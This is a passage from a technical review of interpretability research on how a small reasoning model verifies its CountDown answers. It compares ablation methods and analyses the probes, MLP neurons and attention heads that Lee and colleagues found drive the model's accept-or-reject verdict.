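Counterfactual values did best in each row, but the test favoured them, as Mueller and colleagues point out. They evaluated every circuit by giving the excluded components counterfactual values, so only the counterfactual search matched the test conditions. They also trained a model to implement a known circuit, to check directly whether a method ranked the right connections highest. On that model the order was reversed, with an AUROC of 0.78 for means, 0.77 for optimal constants and 0.73 for counterfactual values.

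Li and Janson got a different result when they used the same replacement to find a circuit and to test it. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect-object task, the loss with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. The two studies tested circuits under different conditions, so their results don't conflict. Neither study includes a task in which a model checks its own work. For research on verification, they mainly support reporting the replacement used and repeating the key ablation with a second replacement.

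### Where and when to ablate

A head produces an output at every token position, and researchers can replace that output at one position or at all of them. Bertolazzi and colleagues used matched templates, which let them estimate effects separately for each position. In the circuit for detecting errors in the final answer, most of the important connections were at the answer itself, in the middle layers, and fewer were at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its verdict. An ablation restricted to the last token would have missed most of that circuit.

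The same could happen in CountDown. The model might compare the result with the target while it processes the result's final digit, before it writes the opening bracket. A later head could then copy the outcome to the position of the verdict. Ablating only at that position would reveal the copying head but not the comparing head. Ablating at all positions would reveal both, but it would also affect how the model reads the puzzle.

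Researchers who ablate during generation also have to choose the steps at which to do it. If they ablate a head at every step, the model may choose different attempts or make arithmetic errors, and either could change the verdict. Lee and colleagues avoid this by ablating only when a verdict is due. However, the head's earlier outputs still affect the model. Models usually store the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them, and in later layers these stored vectors still reflect what the head contributed before the ablation. An ablation at the verdict step therefore tests whether the model needs the head's output at that step, not whether it needed it earlier.

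For a first search, researchers can give the model a fixed trace that ends just before the verdict, ablate the head and measure the logit difference. The model generates no text, so the trace is identical with and without the ablation. A useful second test is to let the model continue and see whether it detects a solution that it has just rejected.

An ablation can change either weights or activations. Lee and colleagues set a head's output matrix W_O to zero. The head's output is W_O times a weighted sum of values, so this has the same effect as setting the output to zero. But a change to the weights applies to every position the model processes while the change is in place. Replacing activations lets researchers choose single positions, and it is the natural way to insert a resampled value, which changes from input to input. Either method works for mean ablation, because zeroing W_O and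 adding the head's mean output as a constant has the same effect as replacing the output with its mean.

### Choosing the unit

The smallest units in these experiments are neurons, followed by heads and whole layers. Whole layers are quick to test, but the results are hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues' model has 36 layers, so 72 ablations would cover every attention layer and every MLP layer. But if removing an attention layer broke the check, any of its 16 heads could be responsible.

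A single neuron usually contributes little, so researchers tend to remove neurons in groups. Setting neurons to zero is an imperfect way to turn them off in this model, because even inactive neurons usually contribute a little.

Heads are a useful compromise, but even a single head may serve several purposes, and removing its output affects every later component that uses it. Ablating a connection is more precise because it replaces the head's output only in the input to one later component. Bertolazzi and colleagues ablate connections. The disadvantage is that a model has far more connections than heads.

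Attention heads are only partly separate in models that use grouped-query attention. Each head has its own W_Q and W_O, but all heads in a group use the same W_K and W_V, so they share keys and values, which saves memory. Qwen2.5-3B, from which Lee and colleagues trained their model, has two sets of keys and values in each layer, each shared by eight heads.

When eight heads share keys and values, researchers can still ablate one of them by replacing its output or zeroing its part of W_O, but changing the keys or values affects all eight. Sharing also makes a single ablation more likely to miss a head's role. The heads have access to the same values at each position and differ only in where they attend and what they write, so if one is removed, another may supply much the same information.

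Lee and colleagues eventually singled out heads 10, 11 and 14 in layer 17. In the usual layout, with heads numbered from zero, heads 8 to 15 share one set of keys and values, so all three belong to the same group. They may draw on one shared source of information rather than being independent detectors. One test would be to replace the shared values at the target's position with their mean and compare the effect with that of removing the three heads.

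### One at a time or together

Ablating components one at a time, often called leave-one-out ablation, finds the ones the model can't do without. It misses redundant components, such as two heads when either one is enough for the model to reach its verdict. Teplica and colleagues note that larger models are often insensitive to such small interventions.

Teplica and colleagues also used component attribution via regression (COAR), which ablates many random subsets of components and fits a linear regression that predicts the model's performance from the list of ablated components. Each coefficient estimates a component's average effect on performance. They ran 2,000 trials for each combination of model and dataset, ablating each attention or MLP layer with a probability of 0.2.

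Random ablation can detect components that leave-one-out ablation misses. Suppose again that either of two heads, A and B, is enough for the model to accept a correct attempt. B is missing in 20% of the trials, and in those trials the verdict depends on A. Removing A therefore lowers acceptance by 20 percentage points on average, which gives A a coefficient of −0.2. With three interchangeable heads, the coefficient would be only −0.04, because removing A matters only when both of the others are missing. A search over many heads would also need a lower ablation probability, since at 0.2 a model with 576 heads would lose about 115 of them in each trial.

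Cumulative ablation ranks components and removes the top one, then the top two, and so on. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did this with heads that help Llama3-70B continue abstract patterns. They ranked the heads by activation patching and ran the ablations on 20 prompts not used for the ranking. Removing the top-ranked heads quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, whereas removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had a similar effect only when almost all heads were gone.

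The set of heads that cumulative ablation finds depends on how the heads are ranked. Lee and colleagues tried several rankings of the heads that attend to the target. When they ranked heads by how strongly each head's weights activate certain MLP neurons, ablating the top three was enough to disable checking. It took eight heads when they ranked by attention to the target, and 17 when they ranked by similarity to their probe. A set of 17 may well include heads that make no difference, because the procedure never tests whether any of them could be left out.

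### The cost of searching

Testing every combination would remove the dependence on a ranking, but the number of combinations grows too quickly.

| Number of heads removed | All 576 heads | Shortlist of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 576 | 33 |
| 2 | 165,600 | 528 |
| 3 | 31,684,800 | 5,456 |

Suppose a researcher tests each combination of heads on 300 fixed traces, at 100 traces per second. Testing all triples of the 576 heads would take about three years, and testing all triples of the 33 shortlisted heads would take about four and a half hours. Even the shortlist has more than eight billion subsets in total, so larger sets still require a ranking.

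Lee and colleagues obtained their 33 heads by keeping only those that put at least 10% of their attention on the target in the prompt when the model reaches a correct answer. This takes little compute because it requires only recorded attention patterns, but it can exclude relevant heads, such as one that reads the target from an earlier "(not 28)" or one that carries the result of the comparison forward without attending to the target.

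Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all components at once, so it is useful for a broader first pass. It can also score better than exact tests of single connections. On the indirect-object task with Qwen-2.5, Mueller and colleagues obtained a score of 0.15 from the gradient-based estimate and 0.49 from exact tests, where lower is better, though they used fewer examples for the exact tests because these take so long. They also point out that the effects of removing connections separately may not predict the effect of removing them together.

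A practical search for the heads that a verdict depends on could go as follows:

1. Collect traces that end just before a verdict, with equal numbers of correct and wrong attempts, and set some aside for the final test.
2. Record each head's mean output at the positions of interest.
3. Shortlist heads by their attention to the target, by attribution patching, or by both.
4. Replace each shortlisted head's output with its mean, one head at a time, and record the change in D for correct and wrong attempts.
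5. Rank the heads. If the single ablations had little effect, rank by attribution or by regression on random subsets.
6. Ablate heads cumulatively in that order until the AUROC falls to about 0.5.
7. Restore the ablated heads one at a time. If checking stays broken without a head's ablation, leave that head restored.
8. Repeat the ablation of the remaining heads on the traces set aside, with a second type of replacement, and then during free generation.

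Rankings can vary with the sample of traces, so steps 4 and 5 are worth repeating on several samples. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), about a competition based on the *MIB* benchmark, reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects were particularly effective for locating circuits.

Step 7 drops heads that the cumulative search included unnecessarily, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set. Restoring heads in a different order may leave a different set. If removing either of two quite different sets disables checking, the model needs at least some heads from each, and neither set is the whole mechanism.

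## MLP neurons that push the model towards a verdict

Attention heads can bring the target number and the written result together, but a later computation still has to turn a match into the word "this". To find that computation in their CountDown model, Lee and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used the logit lens to see which words scored highest in late layers. They then looked for a direction that separates solved from unsolved states, and for MLP neurons whose output vectors point along it.

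For correct attempts, general words for success appeared in earlier layers than the exact verdict, "this". In layer 29, the most likely token was "SUCCESS". In layer 31, two versions of "yes" shared almost all the probability, and "this" became the most likely token only in layer 33.

The results for wrong attempts are harder to interpret. The model writes "not" after every wrong attempt, but "not" had an average probability of only 0.25 at the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's actual output probabilities. Digits were among the next most likely tokens, so some of the recorded states may come from positions where the model was still writing the sum.

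### A direction for solved states

The probes read the residual stream at the end of the written result, just before the opening bracket and one token earlier than the logit lens. Their accuracy on Lee and colleagues' 512 held-out examples therefore suggests that the model has often determined the verdict before it opens the bracket.

Probe accuracy passes 90% after only a few layers. This is odd because the three attention heads that matter most are in layer 17, so probes in earlier layers can't be using their output. Other heads may compare the numbers earlier. The probes may also rely on cues such as the size of the result, or benefit from one label being more common.

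Each probe has two rows of weights, W[0] for "not" and W[1] for "this", and a softmax over the two scores gives the probability of each label:

```
P("this") = 1 / (1 + e^−s),   where s = (W[1] − W[0]) · x
```

Only the difference between the rows matters. Each training step moves them by equal amounts in opposite directions, so they end up nearly opposite, apart from what remains of their starting values. In effect, each layer has one direction, with "this" at one end and "not" at the other.

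Lee and colleagues also used the probe to steer the model. They scaled the direction to length 1, multiplied it by 20 and added it to the residual stream in layers 24 to 36. These are their three examples of pushing the model towards "this" on wrong attempts:

| Target | Attempt, with the result the model writes | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 87 − 38 + 3 = 52 | (not 46) | "Yes, we got it!", then submits the attempt |
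| 68 | 60 + 62 − 34 + 12 = 66 | (not 68) | "exactly!", then submits a miscopied version |
| 74 | 90 − 30 − 27 + 19 = 52 | (not 74) | "Indeed", then tries again and writes "No luck" |

In the first two cases, the model accepted a number that plainly differed from the target. In the third, it seemed to accept the attempt but then resumed searching. Even in the first case, the steered model had rejected an earlier attempt in the usual way.

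Lee and colleagues treat steering as a side experiment and give no success rate. The push was also large, since 13 additions of length 20 add up to about 260 if the direction is similar from layer to layer. The examples show that a strong push along this direction can produce a false "yes", but the model may not depend on the direction without steering.

### Choosing neurons by what they write

To find neurons that match the probe's direction, Lee and colleagues compared every output vector in a layer with that layer's probe using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposites. In each layer they kept the 50 vectors closest to W[1], which they call valid, and the 50 closest to W[0], which they call invalid. This gave 3,600 candidates across 36 layers, or 0.9% of the total, since each layer has 11,008 vectors.

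They then listed the tokens whose embeddings lie closest to each vector, and to the same vector with its sign reversed. These are three of their examples, with the Chinese tokens translated:

| Neuron | Type | Nearest tokens | Nearest tokens after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 30, no. 8233 | valid | correctly, correct, appropriate, accurately | wrong, bad, incorrect, invalid |
| Layer 27, no. 4971 | invalid | inefficient, failed, inconvenient, disadvantage | successfully, successful, smooth |
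| Layer 27, no. 9766 | invalid | impossible, neither, can't see, doesn't exist | might, maybe, may, sometimes |

Valid vectors tended to decode into English and invalid ones into Chinese. Most vectors that decoded into anything readable were in the second half of the model.

Once the probe exists, the method takes little compute because it needs only the weights, but it doesn't account for how active a neuron is. A neuron's push along the probe direction is its activation times the length of its vector times the cosine. A neuron with a cosine of 0.4 that never activates adds nothing, while one with a cosine of 0.1 and an activation of 5 adds half the length of its vector. A quota of 50 also produces candidates in every layer, even those with no relevant neurons.

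Even when a neuron's output vector can be read as words for a verdict, the neuron may not support that verdict. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* on four models that judged factual statements true or false. They selected neurons and other directions in the weights whose output most promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity. To measure each one's effect, they replaced its activation with the value it took on a matching statement with the opposite truth value.

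In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Many of the others had no effect or pushed the model away from the right answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, which is from the same family as the CountDown model, swapping the activations of two neurons reduced the combined true-and-false margin from 18.76 to 8.46 logits. Another neuron with a readable truth-related vector pushed against the correct verdict by 5.7 logits. The models were judging statements from a prompt, so these results don't show which neurons matter in CountDown. They do give reason to expect that neurons selected by the words they promote will include some that have no effect or push towards the wrong verdict.

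Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, suggest one reason for such opposition. In all 12 models they examined, neurons in the last layers tended to have output vectors pointing away from one of the directions they read. Gerstner and Schütze interpret this as a way of removing information that is no longer needed. So a late neuron with a vector near "success" may sometimes reduce the model's confidence in success.

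Lee and colleagues also looked for such vectors in the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, without training a new probe. They used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map from the first model's token embeddings to the second's, then applied the map to the probe direction. The vectors they list in the larger model include one near "successfully" and "solved", and another near "not" and "incorrect". This is weak evidence that the two models check their work in the same way. The map lines up vocabulary, so a direction close to "exactly" and "yes" in one model should end up near the same words in the other. Output vectors near that direction will then decode into similar words, whether or not they help the model verify its work.

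### Removing the valid neurons

To test whether the neurons have a causal effect, Lee and colleagues turned them off by setting the valid vectors in layers 18 to 36 to zero, then applied the logit lens again to 300 correct attempts. They report removing 0.45% of the vectors, but that figure corresponds to 50 vectors in each of the 36 layers. Removing 50 per layer from only layers 18 to 36 would be 950 vectors, or 0.24%.

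| Layer | Top tokens in the intact model | Top tokens without the valid vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | SUCCESS 0.44, OK 0.15 | SUCCESS 0.37, not 0.05 |
| 33 | this 0.50, yes 0.40 | not 0.49, this 0.16 |
| 35 | this 0.86, yes 0.12 | not 0.65, this 0.21 |
| 36 | this 0.98, yes 0.02 | this 0.51, not 0.49 |

The average probability of "this" fell from 0.98 to 0.51, which left it barely ahead of "not". Lee and colleagues conclude that the neurons do not fully explain verification, because "this" is still the most likely token. "SUCCESS" also kept most of its probability in layer 29, so other components must contribute to it.

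The effect on the logit difference is large, though. In the intact model, "not" had a probability below 0.005, so "this" led by more than 5 logits. After the ablation, "this" led by about 0.04. These figures are rough because they come from probabilities averaged over 300 attempts, but they suggest that the valid neurons produce most of the lead, either directly or through later layers. The last layer seems to be a large part of why "this" remains more likely, since "not" was clearly ahead just before that layer.

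The average also doesn't show how many verdicts changed. All 300 attempts might have ended up near 50%, or about half might have flipped to a confident "not" while the rest stayed at "this". Only in the second case would half the checks have failed outright.

Lee and colleagues also ablated the neurons while the model was generating text. Zeroing the valid neurons disrupted validation less often than zeroing the valid and invalid neurons together. The intervention success rate came close to 100% only when they turned off attention heads. All these tests use correct attempts, so they cannot show whether the model lost its ability to tell correct attempts from incorrect ones or only shifted its threshold for accepting an attempt.

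### Why the invalid neurons matter as well

Removing the invalid neurons makes the model reject more correct attempts, which is surprising because these neurons favour "not", so removing them should help "this". Lee and colleagues explain the result by the shape of SiLU, which gives inactive neurons (those with negative gate values) small activations instead of zero.

In the earlier example, a gate value of −1 and an up-projection (the second factor in the activation) of 2 gave an activation of −0.54. The model adds −0.54 times the output vector, so a vector near "incorrect" pushes weakly in the opposite direction, which often lies near words for success. On this account, the invalid neurons give many small pushes towards "this" during a correct attempt, and zeroing the neurons removes them.

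Small effects could be enough because ablating the valid neurons leaves the two tokens with almost equal logits. If each of 950 invalid neurons raised the logit difference by 0.002, together they would add 1.9. Removing them after the valid neurons would reduce the difference from 0.04 to −1.86, and the probability of "this" from 51% to about 13%.

The account only works if the up-projections are mostly positive. Gerstner and Schütze point out that a weakly negative gate gives a negative activation when the up-projection is positive, and a positive activation when it is negative. For an invalid neuron, the four combinations of signs work out like this:

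| Gate value | Up-projection | Activation | Effect of an invalid vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | strong push towards "not" |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | strong push away from "not" |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | weak push away from "not" |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | weak push towards "not" |

Lee and colleagues' explanation corresponds to the third row. In the fourth row the neuron is just as inactive, but it pushes towards "not", so removing it would help the model accept the attempt. If positive and negative up-projections were equally common and equally large among neurons with negative gates, these neurons' small pushes would largely cancel out.

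The second row gives another possible explanation. A neuron with a positive gate and a negative up-projection is strongly active and pushes away from "not", so removing it would also hurt acceptance. Large negative activations do occur. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) reports a neuron whose activation reached 2.76 on code and text about positive and negative values, but −4.53 on a sentence about a delay until 1817, and attributes the change of sign to the up-projection.

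There is a more basic problem with labelling neurons by their output vectors. Gerstner and Schütze note that reversing the signs of both a neuron's up-projection weights and its output vector leaves its behaviour unchanged:

```
SiLU(gate) × (−up) × (−v) = SiLU(gate) × up × v
```

Researchers could therefore reverse an invalid neuron's vector without changing what the model computes, and the neuron might then count as valid. Because the label depends on how the weights happen to be written, researchers also need the sign of the neuron's activation to know which verdict it pushes the model towards.

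Lee and colleagues report activations for the top valid neurons but not for the invalid ones, so their account remains untested. The stronger effect also has simpler possible explanations. The combined ablation removes more neurons, and removing extra neurons might do some damage even if they were chosen at random. It may also cover more layers, since the 0.9% they give for it again corresponds to all 36 layers, whereas they describe the valid ablation as starting at layer 18.

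Recording the gate value and up-projection of each invalid neuron on correct and wrong attempts would settle much of this. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) uses a related measure to choose neurons for steering, keeping only those whose average activation has opposite signs in correct and incorrect reasoning. The same filter in CountDown would select neurons that, on average, push in opposite directions on correct and wrong attempts, whatever their output vectors decode into.

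Researchers could test the SiLU account causally with a method from *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025), which sets negative gate values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. On correct attempts, they would zero the valid neurons and then apply this method to the invalid ones. If the SiLU account is right, this second step should do as much extra damage as removing the invalid neurons altogether. If the pushes come from positive gates with negative up-projections, it should do very little.

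Kong and colleagues used the method to study grammar in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They picked neurons whose gate values are distributed far from a bell curve. Changing the negative values of these neurons, about 1% of each layer, sharply reduced accuracy on grammar tests, while the same change to random neurons had little effect. So small negative values can carry information that a model needs. But they had selected the neurons for their unusual gate values, and the damage was concentrated in grammar, so the result shows that the SiLU account is possible but doesn't make it likely for CountDown.

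Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron that behaves this way in the last layer of OLMo-7B. Its output vector points away from "again". When "again" is a plausible next word, for instance after "once", the neuron's gate value is slightly negative and its up-projection is positive. The resulting negative activation reverses the output vector, which makes "again" more likely. They observed this in the weights and activations but did not ablate the neuron.

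### Contribution to a logit is not necessity

Researchers can also ask how much a neuron adds to the verdict directly, without removing it. If u_this and u_not are the rows of the unembedding for the two verdict tokens, the contribution of neuron j to the logit difference D is

```
contribution of neuron j = m_j × (u_this − u_not) · v_j
```

where m_j is the activation and v_j the output vector. The formula leaves out the final normalisation and anything the neuron does by way of later layers. Adding up the contributions of all the neurons in an MLP layer gives the direct contribution of the layer.

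A component can contribute a lot to a verdict without being necessary for it. Suppose "this" has a logit of 10, "not" has a logit of 5, and one late MLP layer supplies 4 of the 10. Without that layer, "this" still has the higher logit, 6 to 5. An earlier attention head might add nothing directly to either logit but feed three MLP layers that together add 7 to "this". Removing that head lowers "this" to 3, which is below "not", so the verdict flips.

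Percentages of a single logit can also mislead because they can change when the probabilities don't. If other parts of the model added 10 to every token's logit, all the probabilities would stay the same, but the late layer's share of the logit for "this" would fall from 40% to 20%. The layer would still contribute 4 to the difference between the two tokens.

In informal experiments from 2026, a researcher studied what makes the small reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B stop thinking by splitting the logit of the marker that ends its reasoning into contributions from the model's components. One MLP layer near the end of the model's 28 layers supplied about 40% of the logit. The top eight components, mostly MLP layers, supplied 71%, and attention heads contributed very little directly.

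The researcher removed the top four MLP layers together at the ends of sentences, because the 40% alone would not show that the model needs this layer to stop. Without the four layers, the model could no longer end its reasoning, although its text stayed coherent. This is good evidence that stopping depends on at least one of the four, but it doesn't show that the layer with the largest share is necessary.

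The decision to stop also seemed to involve a check. The researcher took the sentence in which the model states its final answer and inserted it earlier in the reasoning, at a point where the model could already give the right answer if made to. The model then stopped in 94% of cases, but in only 8% when the sentence contained a different number. The researcher calls the group of MLP layers a termination circuit and concludes that it compares the stated answer with one the model has already computed internally. However, the answer may already have appeared in the written reasoning, in which case a comparison with that earlier text would explain the result equally well.

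Steering was much less effective here than in the CountDown examples. No single direction could make Qwen3-1.7B stop at an ordinary point in its reasoning, and the best one had about 20% of the effect of copying in the full internal state from the real stopping point. If verdicts in free-form reasoning work the same way, a search that starts from one probe direction, as in CountDown, may find only some of the neurons involved.

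Attention heads in Qwen3-1.7B make only a small direct contribution to stopping, but stopping may still depend on them. If the model compares an answer with something earlier in the text, attention must bring that information in. In CountDown, when Lee and colleagues turned off just three heads in layer 17, the activations of most of the top valid neurons fell to near zero or below.

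## Attention heads whose removal disables checking

The valid neurons can respond to a match only after attention has brought the result and the target together. Lee and colleagues searched 576 candidate heads for the ones responsible, narrowing them to 33 and then to three. With those three removed, the model validated almost none of the correct solutions.

An early post from the same project, *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown* (2025), describes a first experiment on a single puzzle. The model had to make 62 from 11, 5 and 68, and its second attempt was correct. Just after it wrote the result, several heads attended to earlier occurrences of 62. Based on the attention plots, 29 heads were picked by eye and stopped from writing to the residual stream. The model still wrote 62 as the result, but followed it with the odd verdict "(not 62 - 11 + 5)". It then tried and rejected the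 same expression again before moving on to other combinations.

The damage in this trace looks fairly specific. The next five results were arithmetically correct, and each rejection after them repeated the target correctly. If the heads were off the whole time, the model didn't need them for those calculations or for copying the target into a rejection.

### Heads that attend to the target

For the paper, Lee and colleagues stopped choosing heads by eye and used their 10% threshold for attention to the target after a correct result. They call the heads that pass it previous-token heads because these heads attend to a previous occurrence of the current token. Elsewhere, the name usually means a head that attends to the token immediately before the current one.

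One of these heads is in layer 31, and the rest are in layer 22 or earlier. The valid neurons that Lee and colleagues ablated are in layers 18 to 36, so most of the heads come early enough to activate at least some of them.

The paper is inconsistent about how many heads passed the filter. The experiments use 33, which is 5.7% of the total, but an appendix and the main text of one version give 25. The appendix also lists seven subsets of these heads, which together contain 29 different heads. That is more than 25, so 33 is probably right.

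Because the filter uses attention on correct attempts only, it can't separate two kinds of head. These percentages are invented:

| | Attention to the target 28 after the result 28 | Attention to the target 28 after the result 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Head that fetches the target | 40% | 40% |
| Head that detects a match | 40% | 2% |

Both kinds of head pass the filter. The first copies the target forward whether or not it matches the result, so a later component has to compare the two. The second attends to the target only if the numbers agree, so its attention pattern already shows whether they match. Lee and colleagues' description of the heads fits the second kind better, but they would need attention patterns from wrong attempts to confirm it.

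### Scoring heads by the neurons they could activate

To choose among the 33 heads, Lee and colleagues scored each one by how strongly its weights would activate the valid neurons. Each neuron has one row of gate weights and one row of up-projection weights. For valid neuron i, call these rows w_gate,i and w_up,i. The score of a head is then:

```
g_i   = w_gate,i W_O W_V
p_i   = w_up,i W_O W_V
score = (1/N) × sum over i of SiLU(g_i) · p_i
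```

N is the number of valid neurons included in the score. For a whole head, W_O W_V is a matrix, not a vector as the paper describes it, so g_i and p_i each have one entry per coordinate of the residual stream. SiLU applies to each entry separately, and the dot product adds up the results.

Suppose the head gives all its attention to a vector with a 1 in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and nothing else is in the residual stream. The matching entries of g_i and p_i would then be neuron i's gate value and up-projection, and its activation would be the SiLU of the gate value, multiplied by the up-projection. The score sums these activations over all coordinates and averages the sums over the neurons.

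For example, take a residual stream with two coordinates and a single valid neuron, with gate weights (2, 0) and up-projection weights (1, 1).

| Head | Output when it reads (a, b) | g | p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (a, b) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.76 |
| B | (−a, b) | (−2, 0) | (−1, 1) | 0.24 |
| C | (0, b) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

For head A, SiLU(2) × 1 is 1.76 and SiLU(0) × 1 is 0. For head B, SiLU(−2) is −0.24, and multiplying it by −1 gives 0.24. A search guided by the score would remove A first.

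That order could be wrong for the vector the heads actually read at the target, because the score uses artificial inputs instead of what the model stores there. If that vector is (−1, 0), head A writes (−1, 0) and the neuron's activation is only 0.24, while head B writes (1, 0) and the activation is 1.76.

The score also ignores how much attention a head puts on the target. Two heads with identical output weights get the same score even if one puts 10% of its attention there and the other puts 90%, although the second would write a much larger copy.

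Interactions between heads are missing too. Suppose one head writes (1, −1) and another writes (0, 2). The first alone gives the neuron a gate value of 2 and an up-projection of 0, and the second alone gives a gate value of 0 and an up-projection of 2, so the activation is zero in both cases. Together the heads write (1, 1), which makes both values 2 and the activation 3.52. Removing either head would therefore reduce the activation to zero, even though neither head has any effect on the neuron alone.

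Layer normalisation also makes a head's effect on a neuron depend on everything else in the residual stream. For neurons well after layer 17, the layers in between may transform what the head wrote. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore both these transformations and interactions between heads.

Finally, the score favours heads with large weights. Lee and colleagues compare it to the composition score, an older measure of how strongly two components communicate:

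```
composition score = size of (W_1 W_2) / (size of W_1 × size of W_2)
```

The division cancels out the size of the weights. Lee and colleagues' score has no such step, so doubling head A's output weights would raise its score from 1.76 to 7.86. This may not be a fault, since a head with larger weights does write more.

These simplifications have a limited effect because the score only determines the order in which to ablate heads. A poor ranking makes the final set of heads too large, but it can't make a harmless ablation look harmful.

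### Removing the three heads

Lee and colleagues removed heads in order of score, one more each time, until the model failed to validate any solution. When the score used 200 valid neurons, removing three heads was enough: L17H10, L17H11 and L17H14 (heads 10, 11 and 14 in layer 17).

When Lee and colleagues zeroed these three heads at each verdict in their 300 solved puzzles, the intervention success rate was close to 100%, as it was when they zeroed all 33. That rate measures only how often the model stopped accepting correct attempts. As a baseline, they averaged the results from five random sets of three heads and five random sets of 33.

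They write that the model without these heads generates tokens indefinitely, but their test allows only 100 tokens per puzzle, enough for a few attempts. It shows that the model doesn't recognise its solution within that window. The model might still do so in a longer run.

The search for the smallest set of heads seems to have used the final test, so that test isn't an independent check on the choice of heads. But the effect appeared in nearly all of 300 cases, so a lucky choice of puzzles is unlikely to explain it.

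The fall in the valid neurons' activations, often below zero, supports the idea that the three heads activate them. But the heads may also act in other ways, such as by suppressing neurons that promote "not".

The negative activations help explain why removing the heads does more damage than zeroing the valid neurons. A neuron set to zero adds nothing, but one with a negative activation pushes the model away from "this". Removing the heads could therefore do more harm even if they act only through those neurons. Researchers could test how much of the heads' effect passes through the valid neurons by removing the heads while holding those neurons at their normal activations. If "this" became likely again, the neurons would account for most of the effect.

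Lee and colleagues describe the link between heads and neurons geometrically. They define a neuron's receptive field as the set of states that give it a positive activation, and they propose that a verified solution puts the model's state inside the receptive fields of all the valid neurons at once. They call this shared region a polytope, a shape bounded by flat sides. A gated neuron's activation is also positive when its gate value and up-projection are both negative, so its receptive field has two opposite parts. The shared region may therefore consist of several separate pieces, though the ablation results don't depend on its shape.

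### What the model predicts without the heads

Lee and colleagues also applied the logit lens to 300 correct attempts after removing attention heads. Two versions of their paper give different probabilities for the last layer:

| Components removed | One version | Version of 11 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | this 0.98, yes 0.02 | this 0.98, yes 0.02 |
| Valid neurons | this 0.51, not 0.49 | this 0.70, yes 0.28, not 0.01 |
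| Attention heads | not 1.00 | not 0.25, a blank token 0.18, digits 0.05 each |

In both versions, removing the heads does far more damage than removing the valid neurons, but the versions differ on how much the neurons matter. In the May version, "this" still leads "not" by about 4 logits without the neurons, and most of the probability "this" loses goes to "yes", which is also an acceptance. In the other version, removing the neurons leaves "this" and "not" almost evenly split, at 0.51 and 0.49. The May figures therefore suggest that the neurons contribute much less to the choice between accepting and rejecting than the even split does. The even split is probably the older result, since an appendix caption in the May version still gives those numbers.

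The May figures for the heads are almost identical to those for ordinary wrong attempts. Lee and colleagues infer that the model ends up in much the same state as when it hasn't found a solution. The blank token and the digits make the comparison less clear, since some of the recorded states may not precede a verdict.

In the other version, some information about the match may survive the removal of the heads. After the removal, "too" has a probability of 0.11 in layer 32, and "close" has 0.07 in layer 33. Neither word is among the top four tokens in those layers after ordinary wrong attempts. Both words suggest a near miss, so other components may still detect that the result resembles the target. This is weak evidence, because the figures are averages and both words have almost no probability by the last layer. Comparing the logit difference for correct and wrong attempts after the ablation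 would show whether any such information still affects the verdict.

### Larger sets from other rankings

Removing the three heads disables checking, but so does removing certain other sets. Lee and colleagues varied N and tried three other rankings. One ranked heads by their attention to the target. The other two compared each head's output weights with the average input weights of the valid neurons in one case and with the probe in the other. For each ranking, they recorded how many heads they had to remove before every validation failed, counting partial successes as failures.

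| Ranking | Heads removed | Members of the three-head set included | Last head listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with N = 50 | 15 | all three | L17H14 |
| Score with N = 100 | 6 | all three | L17H11 |
| Score with N = 200 | 3 | all three | L17H10 |
| Score with N = 300 | 12 | all three | L17H10 |
| Attention to the target | 8 | L17H10 and L17H14 | L22H14 |
| Similarity to neurons' input weights | 17 | L17H11 and L17H14 | L19H8 |
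| Similarity to the probe | 17 | all three | L13H6 |

The row for N = 100 is garbled in the original. It gives the number of heads as 100 but lists only six. The pool has only 33 heads, so the value of N was probably printed twice.

L17H14 is in all seven sets, L17H10 and L17H11 are each in six, and five sets contain all three. Because the sets overlap this heavily, the larger ones are not separate mechanisms that do the same job. Some of their extra heads were probably included only because a poorer ranking placed them ahead of the heads that mattered.

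The order of the lists supports this. The heads aren't listed by layer, so the lists presumably follow the order of removal. If so, with N = 50 the model could still validate at least one solution after 14 heads were removed, including L17H10 and L17H11. Checking failed completely only when L17H14 was removed too. In all four score-based sets, the last head removed completes the trio.

The lists also suggest that the three heads can partly replace one another. The last of the three to be removed is L17H14 with N = 50, L17H11 with N = 100 and L17H10 with N = 300. In each case, some checking survived while that head remained, though perhaps very little, because a single validated solution is enough to continue the search. Removing each head alone, and then each pair, would show how much one head can do without the others.

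Such overlap would be unsurprising, because the three heads share their keys and values.

Two of the sets leave one of the three heads in place. L17H14 and L17H10 rank highest by attention to the target, but disabling checking completely required removing six more heads, and L17H11 was not among them. Four of the six are in layers 4 to 13. These heads may help form the state that L17H11 uses to find the target, or they may carry information about the match by another route. Either way, intervening on the three heads is particularly effective, but other heads also contribute to the check.

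The probe ranking gives the strangest result. Its first nine heads include all three, yet the search continued to 17. If removing the three is enough to disable checking, removing the other six as well should also be enough. A few validations may have survived, since Lee and colleagues describe the three-head result as "near perfect" in one place and perfect in another. Alternatively, some of the extra heads may normally push the model towards "not", so removing them would make it easier for the model to accept a solution, and a larger ablation could have a weaker effect.

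### The base model

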